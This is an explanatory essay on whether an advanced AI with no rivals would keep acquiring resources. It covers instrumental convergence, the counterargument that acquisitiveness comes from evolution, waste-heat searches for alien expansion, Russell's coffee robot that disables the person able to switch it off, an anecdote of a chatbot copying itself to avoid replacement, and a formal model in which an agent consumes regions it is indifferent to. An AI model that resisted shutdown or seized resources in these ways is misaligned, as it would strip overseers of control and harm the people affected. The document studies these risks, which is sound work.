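# Would an Advanced AI Expand and Acquire Resources Without Competitors?

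## The question and its terms

Researchers disagree about whether an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would keep acquiring resources if it had no competitors. The question belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how people might prevent it. Many forecasts assume the AI would keep acquiring resources. They describe it spreading beyond its first machines and taking more and more land, metal, energy and computing power, until it holds most of what it can reach. Living things also spread, but usually among rivals. It is less clear what an AI without rivals would do.

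Suppose a single AI has the task of keeping an archive readable for the next hundred years. It controls a power station, a data hall and a store of spare parts, which are all it needs. No other agent wants any of this. The land around the site is empty, and nobody has claimed it or its sunlight and ore. The question is whether the AI would take these resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a very similar case in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He observed that people gather far more than their bodies require, and use much of the surplus to gain status, mates, friends and influence. He called it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with no society around it would stop at some modest level, such as enough computing power to run its own mind and a virtual world. Other writers find that inference natural. Part of the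 difficulty is that the phrase "all it needs" is ambiguous. The AI with the archive has enough to do its job, but more resources might still help it do the job better.

*Expansion* here means bringing additional space, matter, energy or computing power under an agent's control. A second data hall counts, and so does a fleet of space probes. Getting more work out of existing machines is efficiency rather than expansion. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro also lists efficiency separately from acquisition in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013).

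### Goals and expected utility

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. In the example, the archive is a final goal and a spare generator is an instrumental one. Money can be a final goal for a miser and an instrumental one for a traveller who needs the fare. Expansion can also be either, since an agent might want territory for its own sake or only for what it could do there.

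Omohundro calls the common instrumental goals "drives", meaning tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge like those people feel. He points out that nobody speaks of a human drive to file tax returns, although filing them serves nearly everyone's goals.

The question presupposes an agent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) roughly defines one as an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. Much software doesn't meet this definition. In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry notes that a chess program's "goal" of winning extends no further than the current game, and that no chess engine resists a reboot when it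 is about to deliver mate. The question of expansion therefore applies mainly to systems with standing goals, and part of the dispute is whether people will build many of them.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number showing how much the agent prefers it. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if the archive is still readable after a hundred years and 0 if it is lost. With its present equipment, the AI has a 98% chance of success, so the expected utility of making no changes is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98. A second data hall, on new land and with new metal, would cut the risk of loss from 2% to 0.5%, but building it would carry a 0.1% chance of an accident that destroys everything. The expected utility of building is therefore 0.999 × 0.995, or about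 0.994.

An agent that maximises expected utility builds the hall, even though the calculation includes no rival. If the chance of an accident rises to 2%, however, the product falls to about 0.975, which is worse than doing nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extra resources can acquire instrumental value for a system that does not want them for their own sake, but whether they do depends on the system and the constraints it operates under. Tarsney cautions that expected-utility maximisation is a substantive assumption about how an agent chooses means, even though it leaves open what the agent wants.

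Bostrom generalised the reasoning into the *instrumental convergence* thesis. He called an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different final goals and circumstances, and he concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. His examples were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and acquiring resources. The definition does not mention competitors, so if the thesis is right about resources, the AI with the archive has a reason to expand even though it is alone. Critics such as Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, object to inferring what agents will pursue from what would be useful to them.

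### Rivals now, later or never

A *rival* is another agent, or another lineage (a line of copies or descendants), that wants the same resources. Writers who imagine an AI "without competitors" often don't make clear whether they mean that no rival exists now or that none ever could.

If rivals already exist, an agent or lineage that does not expand may lose ground to others that do. This *competitive pressure* can push even an agent that wants little to expand. It does not always produce expansion, however. Bostrom remarks that an agent that starts late may find that its competitors have already secured every resource it could have reached.

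An AI that has no competitors today may still expect some later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give two examples in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book about superintelligence. An AI with something to protect might gather matter and build defences in case distant aliens turn up millions of years from now. It might also worry that humans, though harmless in themselves, will build a second superintelligence that contests its resources. Omohundro adds that a system that acquires resources early can use them for longer and gains a first-mover advantage in keeping others from using them. The longer use benefits even an agent that will always be alone, but the first-mover advantage matters only if others may come. Arguments that rely on possible future rivals therefore still explain expansion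 by competition, even though the AI is currently alone. Bostrom conceded that uncertainty about other superintelligences brings in strategic considerations that nobody fully understands, and that these might qualify his examples.

The condition that no rival can ever appear is much more demanding. Bostrom's *singleton* comes close. He defines a superintelligent singleton as one that faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition and can therefore set global policy by itself. But that describes only the agent's present position. Bostrom allows that a singleton may be unsure of its own stability, and so may avoid developing technologies that could threaten it from within. Copies of itself could also be a threat. Omohundro expects each copy of a system to keep protecting itself, because it will be surer of its own commitment to the common goal than of the others'. Perhaps no actual AI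 could ever rule out rivals completely, but the case is still worth keeping because it is the only one in which a reason to expand has to come from the agent's own goals.

### Scarcity without rivals

An agent faces *scarcity* when it has fewer resources than its goals could use, which can happen even without rivals. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi indefinitely. Even in an otherwise empty universe, this AI would always be short of processors, because each additional one would let it calculate more digits. Its goal is *insatiable*, meaning that more resources would always advance it, however slightly. A goal is *satiable* if resources beyond some finite amount add nothing.

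Rivalry can also exist without scarcity. Two farms may draw on the same river when it carries more water than both could ever use. People easily confuse rivalry with scarcity because, in ordinary human life, a shortage usually comes with other people who want the same thing.

Crossing them gives four cases:

| | Satiable goal | Insatiable goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals exist or may appear** | May expand to secure what it needs against others | Expands for the sake of its goal, and also to keep up with rivals or forestall them |
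| **No rival can ever appear** | In dispute: the agent has enough and nobody threatens it | Expands for as long as the gain exceeds the cost |

The lower right-hand cell follows almost directly from the definitions, and the remaining dispute is over how many AI systems would have goals of that kind. In the lower left-hand cell, the behaviour itself is in dispute. Some writers expect an agent to stop once it has enough, while others doubt that many real goals have a point at which the agent has enough. The archive example shows why that doubt is reasonable. If each further data hall adds a little to the probability of success, more resources always help a little, and the AI may belong in the right-hand column even though its all-or-nothing goal looks satiable.

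### Some more, or everything

An argument that an agent would take more than it has is often used as an argument that it would take everything. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 thesis, describes a superintelligent theorem prover that becomes more likely to settle a conjecture with each addition of time, security or computing power. The thesis then moves directly to the conversion of the planet into computing hardware. Omohundro makes a similar jump with a chess robot, which would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, and so breaks into computers and robs banks.

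Thorstad uses human cases to show how wide the gap is. Like most people, Thorstad hopes to draw a monthly salary, but far fewer people rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control of the world. This is only partly because people fear failure. They also care about other things that such conduct would damage.

Even an agent with a single goal and no scruples may stop expanding early. Suppose that each new data hall cuts the remaining risk to the archive by three quarters, but building it carries a 0.1% chance of a fatal accident. The first new hall raises expected utility from 0.98 to about 0.9940, and the second raises it to about 0.9968. A third would lower it slightly, to about 0.9967. So the AI builds two and stops, even though it has land for more.

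For the AI to take everything, the gain from each further step would have to outweigh the effort and resources it required. Bostrom argues that something like this would hold for a technologically mature superintelligence, because self-reproducing probes would make distant resources so easy to collect that even marginal gains would justify collecting them. The thesis of instrumental convergence does not imply this, so it is an additional premise. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even an AI that would stop once fully satisfied might need a solar system or a galaxy first.

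### Three answers

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American) that the urge to dominate and accumulate comes from natural selection, so there is no reason to expect it in an AI that never had to compete for survival. Boudry makes the same argument in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

Omohundro, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that almost any final goal favours acquiring more resources, so an AI would expand even when alone unless its goals gave it a reason not to. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) makes the same claim.

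On the remaining view, the answer depends on whether some amount of resources that people could spare would satisfy the AI. That possibility is behind Carl Shulman's (2010) proposal, in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, to build systems whose resource demands people could easily satisfy, and behind Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*.

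## The view that the urge to expand comes from evolution

In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun argued that being intelligent does not give a system a wish to survive or to rule. They were responding to forecasts of an AI takeover, which often reason from human history that because people are cleverer than other animals and have taken over most of the planet, a machine cleverer than people would presumably do the same. Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and they argue that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which wired survival instincts into even the simplest nervous systems. Intelligence then helped some animals act on those instincts, much as horns and claws helped others. AI systems did not evolve this way, and their designers can use intelligence for whatever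 goal they choose.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had already drawn the same distinction between means and ends. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he called goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself" and complained that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. *We're told to fear robots* (2018), published in Popular Science, bears more directly on expansion. Pinker wrote there that natural selection is a competitive process, and that reasoning in human brains comes with goals "such as dominating rivals and amassing resources". He argued that a designed system need not have those goals, just as jet planes fly better than eagles but nobody worries that they will swoop down and seize cattle. Pinker also expected AI to progress slowly enough to leave plenty of time for corrections. Progress has since been faster than he expected, but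 the distinction between means and ends does not depend on its pace.

Comparing animals is a rough way to test whether intelligence itself produces a drive to dominate. If it does, all the most intelligent species should show that drive. Zador and LeCun point to Asian elephants, whose females live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. The elephants are better evidence because males and females of one species presumably differ little in intelligence but a good deal in the traits selection favored. But these examples concern only dominance over others, and an animal can want more food or land without wanting to rule anyone. They leave open whether the urge to gather resources also comes from selection rather than intelligence.

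Boudry's 2026 essay for Human Progress sees no reason to expect an artificial agent to have the same kind of goals as animals. Animals pursue food, safety and status because these helped their ancestors reproduce, and they nearly always have to stay alive to pursue them, so their goals persist from one situation to the next. People expect the same of AI because, until recently, animals were the only goal-directed agents anyone knew. Boudry would give AI systems goals that are conditional and limited in time, which apply only while the system is running and always yield to further instructions. Designers might also set the reward to zero if the system resists shutdown. He grants that if people let AI systems compete and multiply unsupervised, those that survived millions of rounds of selection would behave like hardy weeds.

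This view includes both a prediction and advice to designers. The prediction that AI systems will lack animal-like goals depends largely on designers following the advice, and they may have reasons not to. For example, someone who commissions an archive meant to last a hundred years wants a system that will keep maintaining it for that long.

On the evolution view, competition among ancestors can explain expansion even when no competitors remain. A settler alone on an empty continent might fence off more land than he could ever farm, simply because he descends from people who outbred their less acquisitive neighbours. An AI in his position would not have inherited this urge, so it would expand only if its goal called for expansion. Proponents of this view disagree with Omohundro and Bostrom about how many goals call for expansion.

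### Civilizations without biology

In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) extends the idea to whole civilizations. He considers civilizations that are safe from most catastrophes, can rearrange matter on a large scale almost at will, and are *postbiological*, meaning that their members are robots or minds running on computers. He is puzzled that futurists who explain human conquest by natural selection expect the same behavior from beings that selection no longer shapes.

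Ćirković sets out two models. In the *Empire-State*, growth meets only soft limits. The civilization spreads among the stars, draws on an ever larger volume of space and keeps adding inhabitants. It eventually becomes a Type III civilization, the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's term for one that uses the energy of a whole galaxy. In the *City-State*, the limits are hard, and the civilization advances by making better use of what it has, above all in computing. Beyond a certain size it would become less efficient, because signals would take longer to cross it and arrive with more noise, so it stays in or near its home planetary system. Ćirković calls both models oversimplified and extreme. He expects reality to be a mix of the two, but thinks the City-State is the better starting point.

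His main reason is that the old motives for expansion would no longer apply. Organisms fill every niche they can reach because doing so improved their chances of survival and reduced the competition they faced. Niche-filling is thus a consequence of natural selection, not a property of life or intelligence as such, and a lineage that changed by another mechanism might behave differently. Minds that can easily copy themselves have no genes to pass on and no minimum population to maintain. He therefore calls the cliché that life fills all available niches "clearly non sequitur" when applied to such minds.

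He also argues that a compact civilization would miss very little. Better technology would let it get more out of the same matter. It could learn about distant places through telescopes and tiny probes without settling them, and beings who want surroundings that suit their wishes could shape a digital world far more freely than a physical one. Such a civilization would not necessarily have to leave even when its star died. Fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and Ćirković estimates that the gravity of the star's remnant could provide at least ten times as much. He also expects interstellar expansion to keep requiring a lot of resources.

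Only one of these reasons, the loss of biological motives, depends on evolution. The rest concern costs and benefits, and would apply to an evolved species too. Losing the old motives also doesn't rule out new ones. Ćirković takes one possible new motive from the historian of science Steven Dick, who thinks that the improvement of knowledge and intelligence drives cultural evolution. More computing hardware might always help with that goal.

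His compact civilization is small only compared with a galaxy. He assumes that it already uses all the energy of its home planetary system, and he allows it to fetch material from neighbouring ones. An AI like this would leave everyone else without sunlight, and it would have made its archive safe long before it reached that scale.

### What an empty sky can show

Astronomy might offer a way to test this idea. *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, 2009) gives the usual estimate that a civilization could colonize the Galaxy in one million to 100 million years. The median Earth-like planet is nearly two billion years older than Earth, so any civilization inclined to expand has had ample time, yet nobody has found a trace of one. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest that the older civilizations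 may be machines. They argue that without natural selection, such beings "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all".

Astronomers can also search other galaxies for the waste heat that energy use produces. A civilization might surround its stars with solar collectors, an arrangement called a *Dyson sphere* (in practice probably a swarm of satellites). The collectors would have to radiate the energy away, mostly as infrared light. In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) used infrared measurements of 19,617 galaxies to work out how much waste heat each could be giving off undetected. If a search of N galaxies finds none with a given feature, then at most about 3/N of such galaxies have it, with 95% confidence. By this rule, at most about 0.016% of nearby galaxies could be turning starlight equal to 21% or more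 of the Milky Way's into heat at roughly room temperature.

Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, object that this method can set an upper limit on waste heat but could never detect any. The method also excludes galaxies whose colours resemble those of active black holes or bursts of star formation, and one of those galaxies could contain an empire. They instead modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 galaxies one by one. Adding a Dyson sphere never improved the model enough to justify including it. They conclude that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have Dyson swarms that capture a quarter of the starlight.

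These surveys are evidence against conspicuous, galaxy-wide expansion, but against little else. The method of Curtis and colleagues can detect a swarm that captures 4–5% of the starlight in an old, quiet galaxy, but in a star-forming spiral the swarm must capture about 20%. They also estimate that an astronomer using the same technique from the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near the Milky Way, would miss a complete Dyson sphere around the Sun, which would fall short of the detection threshold by a factor of about ten. The astronomer could confidently detect humanity only after it had enclosed the equivalent of every star within 5–10 parsecs (roughly 16–33 light-years) of the Sun. Such a survey would therefore miss an AI that took every planet and all the sunlight of its home system, or Ćirković's City-State. Searches inside the Milky Way can look for spheres around single stars,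 and Curtis and colleagues report that these searches have shown such spheres to be rare.

The silence may have nothing to do with motives, since technological life may hardly ever arise or may destroy itself early. In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković called the astronomical argument "not conclusive in itself" and claimed only weak support from it. A year later, he acknowledged that a good explanation of the silence should not need many independent civilizations to behave alike, and that his own "modestly violates" this requirement because nearly all of them would have to stay compact.

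Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, makes the same point. Machine civilizations may well lose interest in prestige and empire, but a few might still want backups of themselves near other stars. Ivliev's condition for sending them is pV > c, where p is the chance, per billion years, of a disaster that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, V is the value the civilization places on its survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the backups. The condition is lenient, since it assumes that backups remove the whole risk and that V and c can be measured on the same scale. Still, c could be small. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun could gather within hours. The condition doesn't depend on rivals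 or inherited instincts, so if it holds, an agent could have a reason to expand that didn't come from evolution. However, sending a few backups, which waste-heat surveys would not detect, is far less expansion than taking all available resources.

### The robot that fetches coffee

When LeCun posted the *Scientific American* article on Facebook in 2019, the AI researcher Stuart Russell attacked its central claim. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a toy *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible situations, an agent's available actions, the probability that each action leads to each situation, and the rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off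 the person. Russell observed that the optimal solution is for the robot to press the button.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and everything else 0. The trip takes ten steps, and at each step there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off. If the robot leaves the button alone, it completes the trip with probability 0.99¹⁰, so its expected reward is about 0.904. If it presses the button before setting out, and pressing doesn't reduce its reward, its expected reward is 1. Even if the risk is one in a million per step, the robot still presses, because 1 is more than 0.99999. It does this without any fear of death or testosterone, since it values staying switched on only as a way to get the coffee.

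LeCun answered that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its interest in self-preservation disappears and anyone can turn it off. This is correct in the model, where no further reward remains, but an AI that had to keep an archive for a century would reach that point only when the century was over. LeCun also thought that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, which he compared to building a car without brakes. He said people could add new terms whenever bad behaviour appeared. If all that failed, he argued, a second machine designed solely to stop the first would win, because specialised machines beat general ones.

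If the designers add a safeguard that subtracts 0.1 for harming the person, pressing the button is worth 0.9. Ignoring the person is worth slightly more, 0.904, so the robot leaves the person alone. But if the risk of shutdown rises to 5% per step, ignoring the person is worth only about 0.599, and the robot presses the button again. A penalty larger than 1 would work at any level of risk, since the coffee is never worth more than 1, but it would cover only the harm that the designers had thought of. Zador himself remarked that an omnipotent robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. The penalty would not apply, because the force field injures nobody. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid robots that nobody can switch off.

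Zador objected mainly to the word "optimal", because real robots are not omnipotent and people would retaliate. If pressing the button brought a 20% chance that others would destroy the robot before it reached the coffee, pressing would be worth 0.8, and the robot would do better to leave the button alone and risk what the person might do. Zador thought that killing people would almost never be the best plan. He compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is valid but hardly natural. Russell's point still holds, because he needed only one case to show that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without anyone giving it a survival instinct. A toy model cannot settle how often real machines would face such a case.

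LeCun added that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones. He asked why solitary animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate if this isn't so. For Russell's robot, though, the subgoal is exactly as strong as the gain it brings. In the original example that gain is about 0.096, which is enough to drive the robot's behaviour because no other incentive opposes it.

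By this stage the participants had largely stopped arguing about where drives come from. LeCun and Zador were defending safeguards, which would be unnecessary if a machine could never acquire a reason to resist shutdown. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher in the thread, concluded that the main disagreement was over whether people can give machines the right goals. He suspected that a 99.9% chance of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

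In 2019 LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Systems that carry out multistep plans have since become common, and the argument returned in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive". He had earlier told an audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned it would be replaced. The magazine compared his story with transcripts from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which testers had told the model to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in a document by the AI company Anthropic. The behaviour of a model given such instructions illustrates his reasoning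 about subgoals quite well, but it is poor evidence for his claim that chatbots "want to survive like we do".

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that a person who goes to get a cup of coffee does not start by accumulating all the world's resources. This is true, but people, unlike Russell's robot, care about many things besides coffee. Her observation also counts slightly against Pinker's view that the urge to expand comes from evolution, since natural selection shaped the people who get their coffee and stop there.

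The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo rejected Hinton's premise, arguing that self-preservation cannot be a subgoal. He holds that a system cares about its own existence only if, like a living body, it must keep maintaining itself through its surroundings or fall apart. Russell's robot would press the button whether or not it cared in this sense, so the objection does not rule out the behaviour. Di Paolo's view does suggest that a machine that cared about surviving might be cautious rather than grasping. He imagines a robot that asks to postpone a task until tomorrow because it might overheat.

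### A threat without a competitor

The person in Russell's example threatens the robot but does not compete with it. The person wants neither the coffee nor the robot's battery, and the robot gains no territory, matter or energy by pressing the button. The example therefore shows that a drive can arise without evolution, but the robot in it does not expand. Without the person, pressing the button would gain the robot nothing, because it would be certain to get the coffee whether or not it pressed the button, and would then have nothing left to do.

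A solitary robot would need some other reason to acquire more than it has. The AI with the archive had one, because a second data hall made it more likely to succeed. Omohundro and Bostrom think almost any goal would give an AI this kind of reason.

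## The view that almost any goal favours taking more resources

On Omohundro's view, a solitary robot would acquire more resources because almost everything it could want to do requires them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) named space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work) as four basic resources. He argued that an agent with more of these can achieve nearly any goal more fully. Omohundro (2016) gave a shorter version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. If a robot's goal is to play good chess, and more resources help it play better chess, then it "should try to get more resources". Neither version mentions a rival. Omohundro thinks the same reasoning covers companies, insect hives and bacteria, and he denies that it holds only for things that evolved.

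An agent can always leave surplus resources unused, so having more cannot make its best plan worse and may allow a better one. It would refuse them only if its goals gave it a reason to. Omohundro (2007) therefore argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that a harmless goal is not enough to make a system harmless. He allows a few exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but calls these goals "perverse" and irrelevant to most real systems.

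The argument depends heavily on whether more resources would help achieve the goal. The chess robot that Omohundro described in 2013 has a utility function that rewards it for winning as many games as possible. That goal has no end point, so the robot can always use another computer or another year. A robot with the equally innocent-sounding goal of winning only this afternoon's game may already have all the hardware that could make a difference.

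Competition does play a part earlier in Omohundro's argument, in his reasons for expecting an advanced AI to maximise expected utility. In the 2008 lecture he argued that any other agent can be exploited, meaning that it can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. This can happen without an opponent, but opponents make it worse because they can look for such weaknesses and profit from them. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that competitors exploit. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to also repair weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, as long as the repair took few resources.

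Bostrom is less sure. He points out that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and saves the effort of correcting them. So an AI that was certain of being alone would have less reason to become a strict maximiser. But it could still see that a second generator would be useful, because that takes only ordinary reasoning about means and ends.

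### From more to almost everything

Bostrom's claim that a mature superintelligence would keep acquiring resources without limit rests on two assumptions about technology. The first is that it could turn matter and energy into whatever served its goal, such as faster computers, backup systems or defences. He wrote that these projects "could easily consume far more than one planet's worth of resources". The second is that self-reproducing probes would let it expand using very few of its own resources, since one successful launch would be enough to reach a large part of the observable universe. He expected its infrastructure to spread outward in a sphere at some fraction of the speed of light, until the accelerating expansion of the universe put the remaining galaxies out of reach.

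Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to take resources from elsewhere. It could use distant matter to build defences around the planet and computers that find better ways to use it. The defences make sense only if there is some threat, but the computers would be useful even in an empty universe. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would add less than the one before. Bostrom thought the agent would continue as long as there was no relevant cost and no other action had a higher expected utility.

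An impatient agent might still keep acquiring resources. Suppose an agent values a benefit 1% less for each year it has to wait, and a probe uses 1 unit of resources at launch and returns 5 units a century later. Those 5 units are worth about 1.83 at the time of launch, so the agent sends the probe. The return from a launch a thousand years from now is worth almost nothing today, but the resources that launch would use are discounted by the same factor, so it is still worthwhile. Bostrom concluded that this kind of discounting doesn't give the agent a date at which to stop.

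Discounting could still prevent the agent from starting. If the probe took two centuries to yield the 5 units, they would be worth only about 0.67 at launch, less than the resources needed to send it. An agent that had to bring everything home would also wait longer for returns from each new frontier, because each would be farther away. Beyond some distance, probes would not be worth sending.

### A universe with one agent

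Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to formalize these arguments mathematically. Their model fits the question closely because only one agent in it makes choices, and any other creatures are part of the environment.

The universe consists of n regions. At each time step, every region is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent chooses one action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action there. In the archive example, the site with the data hall could be one region and the empty valley beside it another.

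The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step without giving the same item to two regions at once. The resources it allocates to a region determine what it can do there, and it then gets some set of resources back. These returns, plus anything it kept in reserve, form the pool for the next step. A resource can be anything that makes further actions possible, including a machine or a technique. The model can also represent space travel by making the agent's actions in a distant region ineffective until it has obtained and spent the resources for the journey.

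A plan specifies every action and every allocation from the first step to the last. A plan is *feasible* if the agent always has the resources it calls for. The agent judges a plan only by the state in which it leaves the universe, and its utility is a sum over regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ(sᵢ) is how much the agent values that state. The agent follows a feasible plan with the highest total value. If several plans tie, the model does not specify which one the agent picks.

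An agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ has the same value for every state of that region. The AI with the archive is indifferent to the valley, since it doesn't care whether grass or solar panels cover the ground. It would act there only for resources that it can use elsewhere.

### Free and cheap lunches

An action is *null* if it yields no resource that the agent did not put in, though it may change the region or use up resources. An action *preserves resources* if the agent gets back at least everything it put in.

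A *cheap lunch* in region i is a series of actions there that is feasible with some given resources, where every action preserves resources and at least one is non-null. The agent needs some resources to start, but it gets them all back and ends up with more. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that requires no resources. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan if it uses only resources that the plan does not allocate to other regions.

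Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the cheap lunch with solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make and later generate that much energy in return. Their definition is stricter, because it requires the agent to get everything back at every step. Panels that take three years to return the energy qualify only if making them and recovering the energy count as one step. During those three years, the agent might need the energy for something else.

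### The lemma and the theorems

Lemma 1 starts from a feasible plan that takes only null actions in region i. If region i has a cheap lunch compatible with this plan, the agent can feasibly take the lunch there and follow the plan everywhere else. If the agent is indifferent to region i, the combined plan has exactly the same utility as the original.

The proof shows that at every step the agent's pool contains everything it would have had under the original plan, because the agent gets back everything it puts into region i. The agent can therefore do everything it would have done in the other regions, and they all end in the same state as before. Region i may end in a different state, but the agent doesn't care about that.

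It follows that if some optimal plan has a compatible cheap lunch in region i, and the agent is indifferent to region i, then there is an optimal plan with a non-null action in that region (Theorem 1). A corollary extends this to free lunches. They are compatible with every plan, so the result holds whatever the agent wants in other regions.

Theorem 2 gives the agent an actual reason to act. Let u be the highest utility it can reach outside region i without any resources from region i. Suppose there is a plan for the other regions and a cheap lunch in region i that meet three conditions:

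1. The lunch is compatible with the plan.
2. The lunch supplies the resources that the plan needs, when it needs them.
3. The plan's utility is greater than u.

If the agent is indifferent to region i, then every optimal plan includes a non-null action there. A plan with only null actions in region i obtains nothing from it and can't do better than u elsewhere, but the agent can do better than u by taking the lunch.

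Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares a little about region i. Let Δuᵢ be the difference in utility between the best and the worst state of region i. If the conditions of Theorem 2 hold and the plan's utility outside region i is greater than u + Δuᵢ, every optimal plan again includes a non-null action in region i. This is because the agent gains more utility from the extra resources than it could lose from any change to the region.

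### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply these results to a toy world they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit per region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent wants 1s. Its utility is the number of 1s in each region multiplied by a weight for that region, added up over all regions.

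Suppose an agent starts with no energy and can act on two regions of four bits each, called home and h. Home has a weight of 1 and h a weight of 0, so the agent is indifferent to h. If home starts as 0000, the agent can burn two of its bits and use the energy to change the other two into 1s, for a total of 2. It does better by burning all four bits in h and changing all four bits at home, for a total of 4. Since u is 2, Theorem 2 applies. No plan that leaves any part of h unburned reaches 4.

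Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version of this. If the regions outside h contain at least m zeros, and the agent cares about all of those regions, then every optimal plan burns either all of h's bits or all but one. One bit may remain because the agent sometimes loses nothing by burning a leftover 0 elsewhere instead.

Caring about h would not necessarily protect it. Suppose that home starts as 0000, h starts as 1100, and h now has a weight of w, between 0 and 1. The agent can burn all of h and reach 4. Alternatively, it can burn the two 0s in h and one 0 at home, use the energy to change the other three home bits, and keep the two 1s in h, for a total of 3 + 2w. The second option is better only if w is above 0.5. The agent burns the 0s in h either way, so if the people living there liked 0s, they would lose them whether or not the agent cared about their region.

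The paper's conclusion that the agent does not leave h alone, whatever its values, is slightly too strong. If h starts as 1111 with a weight of 0.9, the agent does best by leaving it unchanged and burning two of the 0s at home, for a total of 5.6. But this protects the inhabitants only if their world is already the one the agent would have built. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that is very unlikely, because human preferences are complicated and the agent's preferences would be independent of them.

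### An agent that already has what it needs

The Bit Universe also shows how little the agent may take when its goal requires less. The table keeps the weight on h at 0 and varies only home's starting state.

| Home at the start | Best total without using h | Best total using h | Bits of h that the agent must burn to do its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1100 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1110 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
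| 1111 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent has reached the highest total that its utility function allows. Theorem 2 does not apply, because no plan does better than u. Lemma 1 still applies, but it shows only that burning h would not lower that total. Leaving h alone, burning one bit and burning all four are equally good, so the model does not predict which the agent will choose. An agent that chose among its best plans at random might well burn some of h, while one that broke ties in favour of doing less would leave it untouched.

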